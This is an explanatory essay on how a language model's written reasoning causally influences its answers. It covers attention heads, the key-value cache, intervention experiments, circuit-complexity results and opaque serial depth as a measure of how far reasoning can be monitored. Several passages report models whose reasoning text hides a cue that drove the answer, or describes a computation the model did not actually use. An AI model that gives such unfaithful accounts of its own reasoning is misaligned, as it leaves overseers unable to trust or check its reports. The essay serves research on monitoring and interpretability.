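# How a language model's written reasoning affects its later predictions through attention

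## Background: tokens, layers, attention and what counts as a cause

A large language model is a computer program that continues a given text. When asked a question, many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning text, which researchers call a chain of thought, is everything the model writes before its final answer. The model writes the reasoning and the answer in the same way, one small piece at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. A sentence of reasoning can therefore change the answer. To find out whether it did in a particular case, we need to know how the model uses earlier text in a later prediction and have a definition of cause that we can test by experiment.

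Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained models to write the steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before the result, because a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed amount of computation before each output. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in the prompt, which got large models to write out their reasoning without further training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Developers have since trained other models this way.

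### From text to the next token

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Nye and colleagues put spaces between digits to make each digit a separate token, so "2 9 + 5 7" is five tokens. Each token has a position, which means both its place in the sequence and the computation that happens there.

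That computation follows a design called the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues built for translation (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017). Their model had one half that processed the source sentence and another that generated the translation; modern language models keep only the generating half. A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every position. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The 2017 model had six layers in each half, and each hidden state had 512 numbers.

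A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so earlier content can survive many layers.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields probabilities that add up to one. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence and starts the next forward pass. With random draws, the same question can lead to different reasoning texts and different answers.

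### What an attention head copies

Attention is the only part of a forward pass that moves information from one position to another, because the feed-forward network processes each position separately. The model predicts the next token at the position of the most recent token, so every token except that one can affect the prediction only through attention.

Each layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel; Vaswani and colleagues used eight. At each position, a head multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes them in the usual way: the query represents the information a token is looking for, the key represents what a token offers, and the value represents the content it contributes. These descriptions are metaphors for arithmetic.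 Training determines what the vectors encode, and people may not be able to put that into words.

With the queries of all positions stacked as the rows of a matrix $Q$, the keys as $K$ and the values as $V$, the head computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The formula is easiest to follow for one position at a time. The head takes the dot product of that position's query with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides the results by $\sqrt{d}$, turns them into weights with softmax, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights. The division is there for the sake of training. If the components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large scores would push softmax into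 a region where training makes almost no progress.

Suppose that $d$ is 4 and that the query at the third position has dot products of 4, 0 and 2 with the keys at positions one, two and three. Dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 2$ gives 2, 0 and 1, and softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head's output at the third position is then about 0.67 times the first value, plus 0.09 times the second, plus 0.24 times the third. Researchers often say that the third position "reads" the first, or attends to it. A large weight means that the head copied a large share of that value, but it doesn't show whether later layers used the copy.

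In a language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The attention head enforces this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, later positions get no weight. "Causal" here refers only to the order of the tokens.

Because of the mask, an answer cannot draw on reasoning that comes after it. Wei and colleagues used this by rearranging their worked examples to put the reasoning after the answer. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the models then did about as well as with no reasoning at all. If the worked examples had helped only by making relevant knowledge easier for the models to access, the order should have mattered much less.

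### The key-value cache

The mask also prevents a new token from changing the hidden states at earlier positions, so the keys and values there stay the same too. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) writes these as $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$, where $h$ is the hidden state at a given layer and position. Software can therefore store the keys and values in a key-value cache and reuse them. The model processes the whole prompt in one pass and fills the cache with its keys and values. Each later step then computes a query, key and value for the new token only.

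Old queries don't need to be stored. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) shows that a head's output at step $t$ is the weighted sum of the values at positions 1 to $t$, and the only query in that expression is the one at $t$. The cache still uses memory in proportion to the length of the text. *BeaconKV* (2026) describes this growth as a major bottleneck for long reasoning, so engineers look for ways to compress the cache or discard parts of it.

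Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that the cache contains only what the model would compute again from the same tokens. The tokens alone therefore carry information from one forward pass to the next, and the cache is not a private memory alongside them. They compare the model to a person in front of a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and in each interval may read the board and add one word.

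The comparison with a board correctly describes what persists, but it can mislead about what a later position receives, which is keys and values computed from hidden states rather than the bare word. Those hidden states already contain material from the preceding context, so the token "13" after a line about a triangle can supply quite different content to the same head than "13" after a line about a bus timetable.

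### Cause as a difference under intervention

X causes Y if changing X, while the rest is held fixed, changes Y. Such a deliberate change to one part of a process is called an intervention, and its result distinguishes a cause from a mere sign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the example of a barometer. Low air pressure lowers the barometer reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm very well, but moving the needle doesn't cause one. Similarly, a correct derivation may come before a correct answer without having produced it, because the question may have produced both.

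The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing a value from setting it. $P(Y \mid X = x)$ is the probability of Y when we observe that X has the value $x$, and $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$ is the probability of Y when someone sets X to $x$, which cuts X off from its usual causes. If X is the barometer's reading and Y is a storm, observing the reading changes the probability of a storm, but setting it does not.

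In a language model the question takes the place of the air pressure, the reasoning text that of the barometer, and the answer that of the storm. Two causal paths are possible. On the route through the text, the question shapes the reasoning and the reasoning shapes the answer. On the direct route, the question determines the answer whatever the reasoning text says. To measure the first, an experimenter keeps the question $q$, replaces the text $r$ with another text $r'$, and compares the probability of an answer $a$:

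$$P(a \mid q, do(r)) - P(a \mid q, do(r'))$$

Given the same tokens, a model computes the same probabilities, whether it wrote those tokens itself or a person typed them in. Experimenters can therefore rerun the same case as often as they like with one sentence changed.

Not every alteration is a good intervention. The *Encyclopedia* requires a "surgical" change, one that can affect Y only by way of X, and illustrates the failure with a drug trial in which patients recover because they receive a treatment, although the drug itself does nothing. Similarly, deleting a sentence from a text removes what the sentence stated but also shortens the text, which alone might change the answer. To test the effect of content, an experimenter has to keep the length comparable, for instance by substituting a different sentence.

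Whether one step counts as a cause of another also depends on what is held fixed. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) defines a reasoning step as a direct cause of a later one if removing it, while keeping all the other steps as they are, changes the later step's meaning. For example, a text might compute the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm by adding the squares of the legs to get 169, taking the root to get 13, and adding the three sides to get 30. Removing "169" but keeping "13" might well change nothing, because the final sum uses the 13 and not the 169. If the model instead had to rewrite the later lines starting from a wrong number in place of 169, it might get a wrong root and a wrong perimeter. The 169 would then be an indirect cause of the answer, which an experiment that held the "13" fixed would miss.

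Finally, the measured size of an effect applies only to the model and questions tested. Written reasoning may determine a model's answer to a hard question but make no difference to an easy one that the same model can answer immediately.

### Influence and truthful description

The literature often uses "faithfulness" to cover two separate questions, whether a reasoning text influenced the answer and whether it truthfully describes how the model computed the answer. *RFEval* (2026) counts a model as faithful only if its reasoning is consistent and has causal influence on what follows. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful explanation. The steps must be relevant to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on them, the text must disclose every critical causal factor, and the reasoning should be sound. The first two conditions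 concern influence, and the third concerns description. The fourth concerns the quality of the reasoning, which is a separate matter because a model could reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

One of their examples shows how easily the questions are confused. Someone adds to the triangle problem the false hint that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. The model copies "32" into its last step and concludes that the perimeter is 32 cm, without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues treat this as a conclusion that does not depend on the reasoning. By the interventionist definition, it may depend heavily on the reasoning, because changing the 32 in the last step back to 30 might change the conclusion too. The reasoning is clearly faulty as a description of how the model got its answer, because it omits where the number came from.

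Levy and colleagues illustrate the separation with an example that doesn't involve a language model. The Catalan numbers are a sequence in which each term follows from all the earlier ones. A program that computes the sixth term writes down 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14, reads them back, and gets 42. It needs every number on the list to get the result, but the list does not contain the rule. A variant of the program could write 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, subtract 10 from each number whenever it reads them, and still get 42. Its notes would influence the result exactly as before, but anyone who took them at face value would be wrong. The example shows only that this can happen, and how often language models use words in a private sense is an empirical question.

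A model can also give a false description of its computation that had no influence on its answer. Barez and colleagues recount an analysis of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which researchers traced the internal computation behind "36 + 59". The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, which combined a number near 36 with a number near 60. When the model was asked how it had found the sum, its reply described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The reply left out the lookup. Because the reply came after the answer, the mask prevented it from influencing that answer.

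In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured both description and influence in the same models, using multiple-choice questions. To test description, they added a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. They then selected the cases where the cue changed the model's answer to X and checked whether the reasoning text acknowledged using it. To test influence, they fed the reasoning back one step at a time and recorded the probability of the final answer after each step. In some distilled models, which learn from the reasoning texts of a stronger model, texts that did not acknowledge the cue still raised the probability of the cued answer over successive steps. QwQ-32B, a model trained by reinforcement learning, showed the opposite pattern on graduate-level science questions. Its texts acknowledged the cue,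 but the probability of the cued answer started high and hardly changed.

The evidence is stronger for the distilled models. A rising probability shows that the added text made a difference, though not which feature of the text was responsible. A flat probability is harder to interpret, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues did not rewrite the reasoning to test whether a contrary text would have changed the answer. Acknowledging one planted cue is also a narrow test of truthfulness. The answer changed after reasoning in 65% of cases for distilled models, compared with 25% for models tuned to follow instructions and 24% for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

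Training gives some reason to expect that a model's written reasoning can influence its answer without accurately describing its computation. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and for placing the reasoning between prescribed markers, but put no constraint on what the reasoning said. During training, the reasoning grew longer and the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer earned a reward whether or not it described the computation correctly. When OpenAI presented o1, it said the chain of thought would let the company "read the mind" of the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

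## How a written token reaches the final answer

GSM8K, the set of word problems that Wei and colleagues used, includes one about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, and the question is how much she earns per day. A model might write "9 left" before it answers. If the "9" affects the answer, it does so through the same fixed series of steps as every other token the model writes.

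### From sampled token to keys and values

The model computes the probability of "9" at the position just before it. The last layer's hidden state there gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, say 0.7 for "9" and 0.2 for "8", and the software draws one token. No further layer computes keys and values from that final hidden state, so its content can reach later positions only through the token drawn. But the lower layers at the same position leave keys and values in the cache, and these may still contain information that "8" was a candidate.

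In the next forward pass, "9" is the input at a new position. The model looks up the vector for "9" in its embedding table, and the vector goes up through the layers. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, write out what each layer of a typical recent model computes. Leaving aside a rescaling of the hidden state $h$, the query, key and value at position $p$ are

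$$q = R_p W_Q h, \qquad k = R_p W_K h, \qquad v = W_V h$$

The three $W$ matrices are learned. $R_p$ rotates a vector by angles that grow with $p$, which makes the dot product of a query and a key depend on the distance between their positions. The value is not rotated, so for a given hidden state, the distance affects how strongly a head attends to the "9" but not what the head copies.

In the first layer, the value depends only on the token itself. Attention then adds information from earlier positions, so from the second layer on, the keys and values can reflect that this "9" is the number of eggs still to be sold. The version of Google's Gemma 3 that Qasim and colleagues used has 34 layers with four key-value heads each, so every token adds 136 keys and 136 values to the cache, each 256 numbers long.

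Each position after a written token computes its own queries and can attend to that token. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026) shows a case in which Qwen3-8B wrote the word "round" while working on a logic problem, and one attention head then attended to that word from many later positions. A written token can also affect the answer indirectly. If a "9" leads the model to write "9 × 2 = 18" on the next line, the answer position may attend only to the "18", but the "9" has still affected the answer.

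### One head in numbers

This example uses a single head at the position where the model is about to write the answer, with each value reduced to one number. After division by $\sqrt{d}$, the head's scores are 4 for the written "9", 1 each for the "16" and the "2" in the question, and 0 for the first token of the prompt. Softmax exponentiates these to about 54.6, 2.72, 2.72 and 1, then divides each by their sum of 61.04.

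| Token | Score | Weight | Toy value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "9" (written by the model) | 4 | 0.895 | 9 | 8.05 |
| "16" (question) | 1 | 0.045 | 16 | 0.71 |
| "2" (question) | 1 | 0.045 | 2 | 0.09 |
| First token | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |

The output is about 8.85. Now someone changes the written "9" to "8", which changes its value to 8 but leaves its key the same. The scores and weights don't change, and the output falls to about 7.96. The drop is the token's weight times the change in its value, 0.895 × 1.

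In a real model, the key would usually change too, because the model computes it from the same hidden state as the value. Softmax would then redistribute the weight over all four tokens. If the score of the "8" were 1 instead of 4, each of the three numbers would get a weight of about 0.297 and the output would be about 7.72. That is close to 7.96, but more than half of it (4.75) now comes from the "16". If the head couldn't read the written number, the output would still be about 7.60. When values are single numbers, quite different attention patterns can produce similar outputs. Real values, however, are long vectors, which can represent "8" and "16" along different directions.

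The model then adds the head's output to the hidden state at the answer position, and the remaining layers process the sum. Suppose the only likely candidates for the answer are "18" and "16". Their scores are 3 and 1 after the text "9 left", and 1 and 3 after "8 left". The probability of "18" is then about 0.88 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. The difference, 0.76, is the effect of the written number on the answer "18" under the interventionist definition.

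Other attention heads could weaken this effect. If one of them attends to the 16, the 3 and the 4 in the question, later layers may recompute the 9, and the model may answer "18" regardless of the number written in its reasoning.

### Why inserted text acts like generated text

None of these steps depends on whether the software sampled the "9" or a person typed it. The embedding table returns the same vector in both cases. The cache could make a difference only if it held something that the tokens don't determine.

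Qasim and colleagues tested whether models write the same tokens without a cache. Six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, each wrote 30 tokens twice, once using the cache as usual and once discarding it after each token and processing the whole sequence again. Both runs always picked the most probable token. All six models wrote the same 30 tokens both ways, and the runs without a cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. The method failed on a longer test with Gemma 3. In 29 of that model's 34 layers, a position can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, and the simple recomputation didn't handle positions the way these layers require. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about what guessing would give. The fault was in how the cache was reconstructed, since the tokens and the model's fixed rules still determine what it should contain.

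Processing a text all at once is exactly equivalent to processing it token by token only in exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums, and the two methods add in different orders. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the texts may diverge from there. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared runs with and without a cache on GSM8K, using three models that stored numbers in 16 bits. The two texts differed somewhere in all 31,500 pairs of runs. In a smaller test with 32-bit numbers, no tokens differed.

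The second result supports rounding as the cause. It is hard to judge from the first result how often rounding matters, because the models solved at most 6.6% of the problems in any condition, and in the smaller test the 16-bit runs had a flip rate of only about 1%. A cache also limits the new error at each step because, as *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) explains, only the newest token goes through the layers. An experimenter who compares an original text with an altered one can largely avoid the problem by processing both the same way.

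A model processes the same text in the same way whether it generated the text or an experimenter inserted it. This makes prefix completion possible, in which an experimenter supplies a fixed reasoning text and lets the model continue from there. However, another author's text usually differs from what the model would have written, and models can respond to the difference. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of five models' predictions on their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Entropy is low when a model puts most of the probability on a few tokens. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (the unit of entropy) at about 70 billion. A version of Llama 3.1 that had only its initial training on text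 showed no such gap.

G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to an internal measure of surprise, which is high when the latest token was unlikely according to the model's earlier predictions. The model can make this comparison using the keys and values at the preceding positions. No hidden label shows who wrote the text, so if a person typed exactly the tokens the model would have written, the surprise would be the same. When an experimenter alters the reasoning text, the answer may therefore change partly because the new text is unexpected. The experimenter can reduce this risk by drawing the replacement from the same model's outputs.

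Models are much worse at reporting such changes. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the reasoning texts they gave to four open reasoning models and asked the models which ones had been changed. The models did only modestly better than chance when warned that the text might be altered, and no better than chance without the warning. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's reasoning as in their own. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they could point to it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but they almost never located a paraphrased or deleted step. The most capable commercial models may do better, but Napa and colleagues could not test them because their developers don't let outside users supply the reasoning text.

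A model can read text inserted into its reasoning, but the text may not affect its answer. *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025) describes an experiment with competition mathematics in which the experimenters added a correct solution to a model's unfinished reasoning, worded as if the model had written it. On one problem, the model almost always gave a wrong answer anyway. On another, it consistently accepted the solution only when the experimenters inserted it after a certain amount of the model's own reasoning.

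### State over Tokens

Levy and colleagues build their account of reasoning on the fact that only tokens persist. In computing, a state is the information that a process needs in order to continue. They write $S_0$ for the user's input, $S_k$ for the whole sequence after $k$ more tokens, and $M$ for one run of the model including the draw of a token:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means that the new token is added to the end of the sequence. $M$ is the same function at every step, and its only inputs are the sequence and the random number that decides the draw. This is the formal version of the whiteboard comparison, in which a person whose memory keeps resetting can rely only on what is written on the board. Levy and colleagues point out that the word "scratchpad" suggests a weaker dependence on the written text, because a person who takes notes on a scratchpad also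 remembers things that are not in the notes.

A state also differs from a log. A log records what a process did, whereas a state only has to contain what the next step needs, and different computations can lead to the same state. The Catalan numbers show this. From the list 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the program gets the next term by multiplying the list with its own reverse, term by term, and adding up the products:

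$$1 \cdot 14 + 1 \cdot 5 + 2 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 + 14 \cdot 1 = 42$$

The list leaves out these multiplications and the addition. Levy and colleagues also imagine a program that computes two terms in each call and writes down only the second, so that it needs three calls instead of six. It would write 1, 5 and 42 (the paper gives 1, 2 and 5 as the intermediate values, which seems to be a slip). Each call would have to recompute the missing terms. The written terms would give the program enough state to continue, but they would not show a reader everything it had computed.

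This account of what passes from one step to the next is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether language models use words in a private sense. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may push models towards the ordinary sense. A simple test is to change "9 left" to "8 left" in the egg problem. If the answer moves from 18 dollars to 16, the model has treated the digit much as a human reader would.

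### What a reasoning position holds besides its word

The state $S_k$ begins with the question, which every position in the reasoning text can attend to. The hidden states at a position may therefore contain information from the question that the word there doesn't express. In "9 left", for example, the hidden states at "left" might contain the price of an egg. A later position that attends to "left" would then receive the price.

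Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) showed in *Reading Between the Dots* that such relays can affect answers. They asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and put the same row of meaningless dots between each question and its answer. They then took pairs of questions that differed only in the fact to look up, and replaced the keys and values at the dots in one run with those from the other. The dots were identical in both runs, so only the hidden content changed. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about rank 96 to about rank 11 among the model's possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

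The attention weights are consistent with this result, though the swap is stronger evidence because it changed the model's answers. Without the dots, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 gave the question as much as 15.8% of its attention. With the dots, that share dropped to 3–4% at the same layer, while the dots received 13–18%, and the dot positions attended to the question.

Dots are an extreme case, since they have no meaning relevant to the problem. Brauer and colleagues also applied the logit lens to written solutions to systems of equations. The logit lens converts a hidden state from any layer into token scores as if it came from the last layer. Each intermediate value became visible just before the position where the model wrote it down. In ordinary reasoning of this kind, the hidden computation seems to follow the text more closely.

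The hidden states in ordinary reasoning can hold more information than the written words. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had a model solve GSM8K problems step by step and saved its hidden states. They then asked it for only the answers to the same problems, and replaced the hidden state at the last position of the prompt with a saved one. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, including some where the original reasoning had gone wrong, at least one replacement led to the correct answer.

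That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each problem allowed many attempts, one for every reasoning token at each of about half the model's layers. The success rate of single replacements is more informative. It averaged 41.8% for hidden states at verbs and 13.2% for those at numbers used in a calculation. If only the written word mattered, one would expect replacements at numbers to succeed more often. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the replacements still worked, so disturbing the model accounts for some of the effect.

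A replaced state might also work by getting the model to reason again, since the question was still in the prompt and the model could write several steps after the replacement. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared successful and unsuccessful replacements to find a direction for each question, then used that direction to rotate a single hidden state. The model then answered correctly more often than with its original reasoning and wrote far fewer tokens, with steps only where the question required them. The hidden states clearly contain something useful, but it may be partly a tendency to work through the problem and only partly the solution.

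In a further example, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, gave an image-processing model a question about an adult chasing a child, followed by the picture. Positions in the picture that the logit lens had decoded as "boy" and "running" when the question came last were now decoded as "ahead" and "chase", so the picture's hidden states had taken up part of the question. Accuracy did not fall when the experimenters blocked the answer position from attending to the question. Abhinandan and colleagues note that the question can still reach the answer through the tokens in between. But the model did not use this information well, since accuracy was lower with the question before the picture than after it.

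A model can also pass on the question by restating it in its written reasoning. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) reports that a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 attended more to its own restatement when it solved a GSM8K problem correctly, and more to the original question when it failed. This is a correlation, and easier problems might produce both the attention pattern and the correct answers. Even if the restatement does matter, changing its words alone would not show whether the answer depended on the words or on their hidden states, because the two carry much the same information.

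### The causal graph

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) defines the order of dependence among the tokens. With $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reasoning tokens and $y$ for the answer tokens,

$$r_i = \text{LM}([x, r_{<i}]), \qquad y_j = \text{LM}([x, r, y_{<j}])$$

In the corresponding causal graph, an arrow runs from each item inside the brackets to the token on the left. The question has an arrow to every reasoning token and every answer token. Each reasoning token has an arrow to every later reasoning token and every answer token, and no arrow runs from a later token to an earlier one.

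The relays become visible if we split each reasoning position into its written token and its hidden states. The hidden states receive arrows from the question, from the earlier positions and from the written token itself. They send arrows to later written tokens and to the answer. The question can now influence the answer in three ways:

- The answer position attends to the question itself.
- The answer position attends to a reasoning position whose hidden states contain information from the question, whatever word stands there.
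- The question influences which words the model writes, and those words influence the answer.

The first two make up the direct route, because neither depends on the content of the reasoning text. The third is the route through the text.

Replacing "9" with "8" in the egg problem removes the arrows into the written token but leaves all the others in place, so the position of the "8" still attends to the question. If the model still answers "18", it may have attended to the 16, the 3 and the 4 when it produced the answer, or it may have used a 9 computed at an earlier position. The experiment doesn't show which happened, but in both cases the answer came by the direct route.

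The two routes do not necessarily have fixed shares that add up to the whole effect. A hidden state combines the written token with its context, and the "9" leads to 18 dollars only because the question sets the price at 2. If the price were different, changing the "9" to "8" would have a different effect.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests the two routes against each other. It combines the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, in which the model had chosen a different action, and makes the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.598 to 0.673 to the action that belonged to the reasoning, and 0.129 to 0.165 to the action that belonged to the prompt. The reasoning had more influence than the prompt even when only its first tenth was present.

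The prompt still affected the model's choice. With about 90% of the reasoning in place, the model's top choice matched the reasoning in 68.9% of these pairs, compared with 98.5% when the prompt and reasoning belonged to the same action. The borrowed reasoning may also have described the situation it came from, so some of its influence may have come from new facts about the decision rather than the steps of the argument.

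## Why writing tokens allows longer computation than one forward pass

A model can often choose between two actions without written reasoning, but it can't solve some other problems unless it writes something down first. This limit comes from the direction in which information moves through a transformer.

### The way back to the first layer

An attention head in layer 21 computes its keys and values from the hidden states that layer 20 produced, so information that moves to a later position also moves up a layer. If a model with 26 layers works out an intermediate result in layer 20, later positions can use that result in layers 21 to 26 but not in their first 20 layers, however many positions follow. Extra positions without content, like the dots in Brauer and colleagues' experiment, therefore let the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer chain of calculations that depend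 on each other.

Sampling gets around this limit because the new token enters at the first layer and all 26 layers can process it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this fact. In an ordinary transformer, a written token is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

Each written token carries only a little information from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry at most $\log_2 131{,}072 = 17$ bits, and it carries less when the context makes most of those tokens unlikely. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of Gemma 3 1B. This model has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which raises the limit to 18 bits. One of its hidden states consists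 of 1,152 numbers of 16 bits each, or 18,432 bits in total, so the model would have to write at least 1,024 tokens to spell out a single hidden state in full. It can therefore pass on only a small part of what it has computed, though this is enough for many problems.

### What the theorems establish

Complexity theorists have made this argument precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input length $n$ grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$. The gates are NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT may have any number of inputs.

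*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results for problems with a yes-or-no answer. All the results in this table assume a fixed number of layers and heads, and numbers with about $\log n$ bits of precision.

| Written steps before the answer | What a transformer can solve | Type of attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax or averaging |
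| About $\log n$ | Only problems in TC0 | Softmax |
| About $n$ | Every problem that takes linear time, and none that needs more than quadratic time | Averaging |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly the problems that take polynomial time | Averaging |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer program can solve | Softmax |

Averaging attention, a simplification used in proofs, divides the weight equally among the positions that tie for the highest score and gives the others none. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps. Both that paper and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cover the logarithmic case.

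The proof for a transformer that writes nothing replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit of fixed depth that does the same arithmetic. These circuits need MAJORITY gates because attention has to average $n$ numbers. Since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit also has a fixed depth.

A logarithmic number of steps adds little because the model could write so few different texts. If each step is one of two symbols, $\log_2 n$ steps allow only $n$ texts. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick the one the model would have written, which takes more gates but hardly any more depth.

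With polynomially many steps, a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one at a time on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a token for each step of the machine and uses attention to recover the tape's contents. It adds up the machine's past movements to get the current position on the tape, finds the most recent earlier step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step. The proof therefore relies on the model using its own earlier tokens at every step.

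In these theorems, the advantage of writing many steps depends on the conjecture that TC0 differs from polynomial time, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. The results also depend on the assumed precision. With a fixed number of bits, a transformer that writes at most about $\log n$ steps can solve only problems in a smaller class, AC0, whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. All of the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they can't be used to determine whether a particular model will fail on a particular question.

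### Following five objects through a series of swaps

Put the objects A, B, C, D and E in places 1 to 5 and then swap the contents of two places, six times in a row. Which object ends up in place 5? A model could write out the arrangement after every swap:

| Places swapped | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| 3 and 5 | B E A D C |
| 1 and 4 | D E A B C |
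| 2 and 3 | D A E B C |
| 4 and 5 | D A E C B |

The answer is B. To write each row, the model needs only the row above and the next swap. For each letter, it attends to the swap to determine which place in the row above to copy from, then copies the letter there. The hundredth swap takes no more layers than the first, so the model can handle as many swaps as it has room to write. Written tokens carry little information back into the model's early layers, but they carry enough here, because specifying one of the 120 possible arrangements of five objects takes less than 7 bits.

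If the model has to answer immediately, it must work through all six swaps in one forward pass. It could apply one swap per layer, which would limit a model with 26 layers to 26 swaps at most. A quicker way is to work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps at the same time, then combine the pairs with each other, and so on. For example, the first two swaps together move the object in place 2 to place 1, the one in place 5 to place 2, and the one in place 1 to place 5. This method takes 3 rounds for 6 swaps, 10 rounds for 1,000 and 20 rounds for a million.

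Even so, the number of rounds grows with the number of swaps, so a fixed number of layers will be too few at some length. Most theorists believe that no faster method would make a fixed number enough. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved that combining a long series of rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve in a depth proportional to $\log n$. TC0 circuits, which have fixed depth, could therefore do it for every length only if TC0 contained all of NC1. With four objects or fewer, the problem is in TC0, so the standard example uses five.

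The quicker way works because one can combine two swaps without knowing where the objects are. Many problems don't seem to have such a shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve this planning problem in general.

### Opaque serial depth

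The theorems compare types of transformer, but they don't give a number for a particular model. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything a person can interpret. In an ordinary language model the tokens are the interpretable points, so this is the depth of one forward pass at the maximum context length. Writing more reasoning within that length doesn't increase the opaque serial depth, because every new token interrupts the chain.

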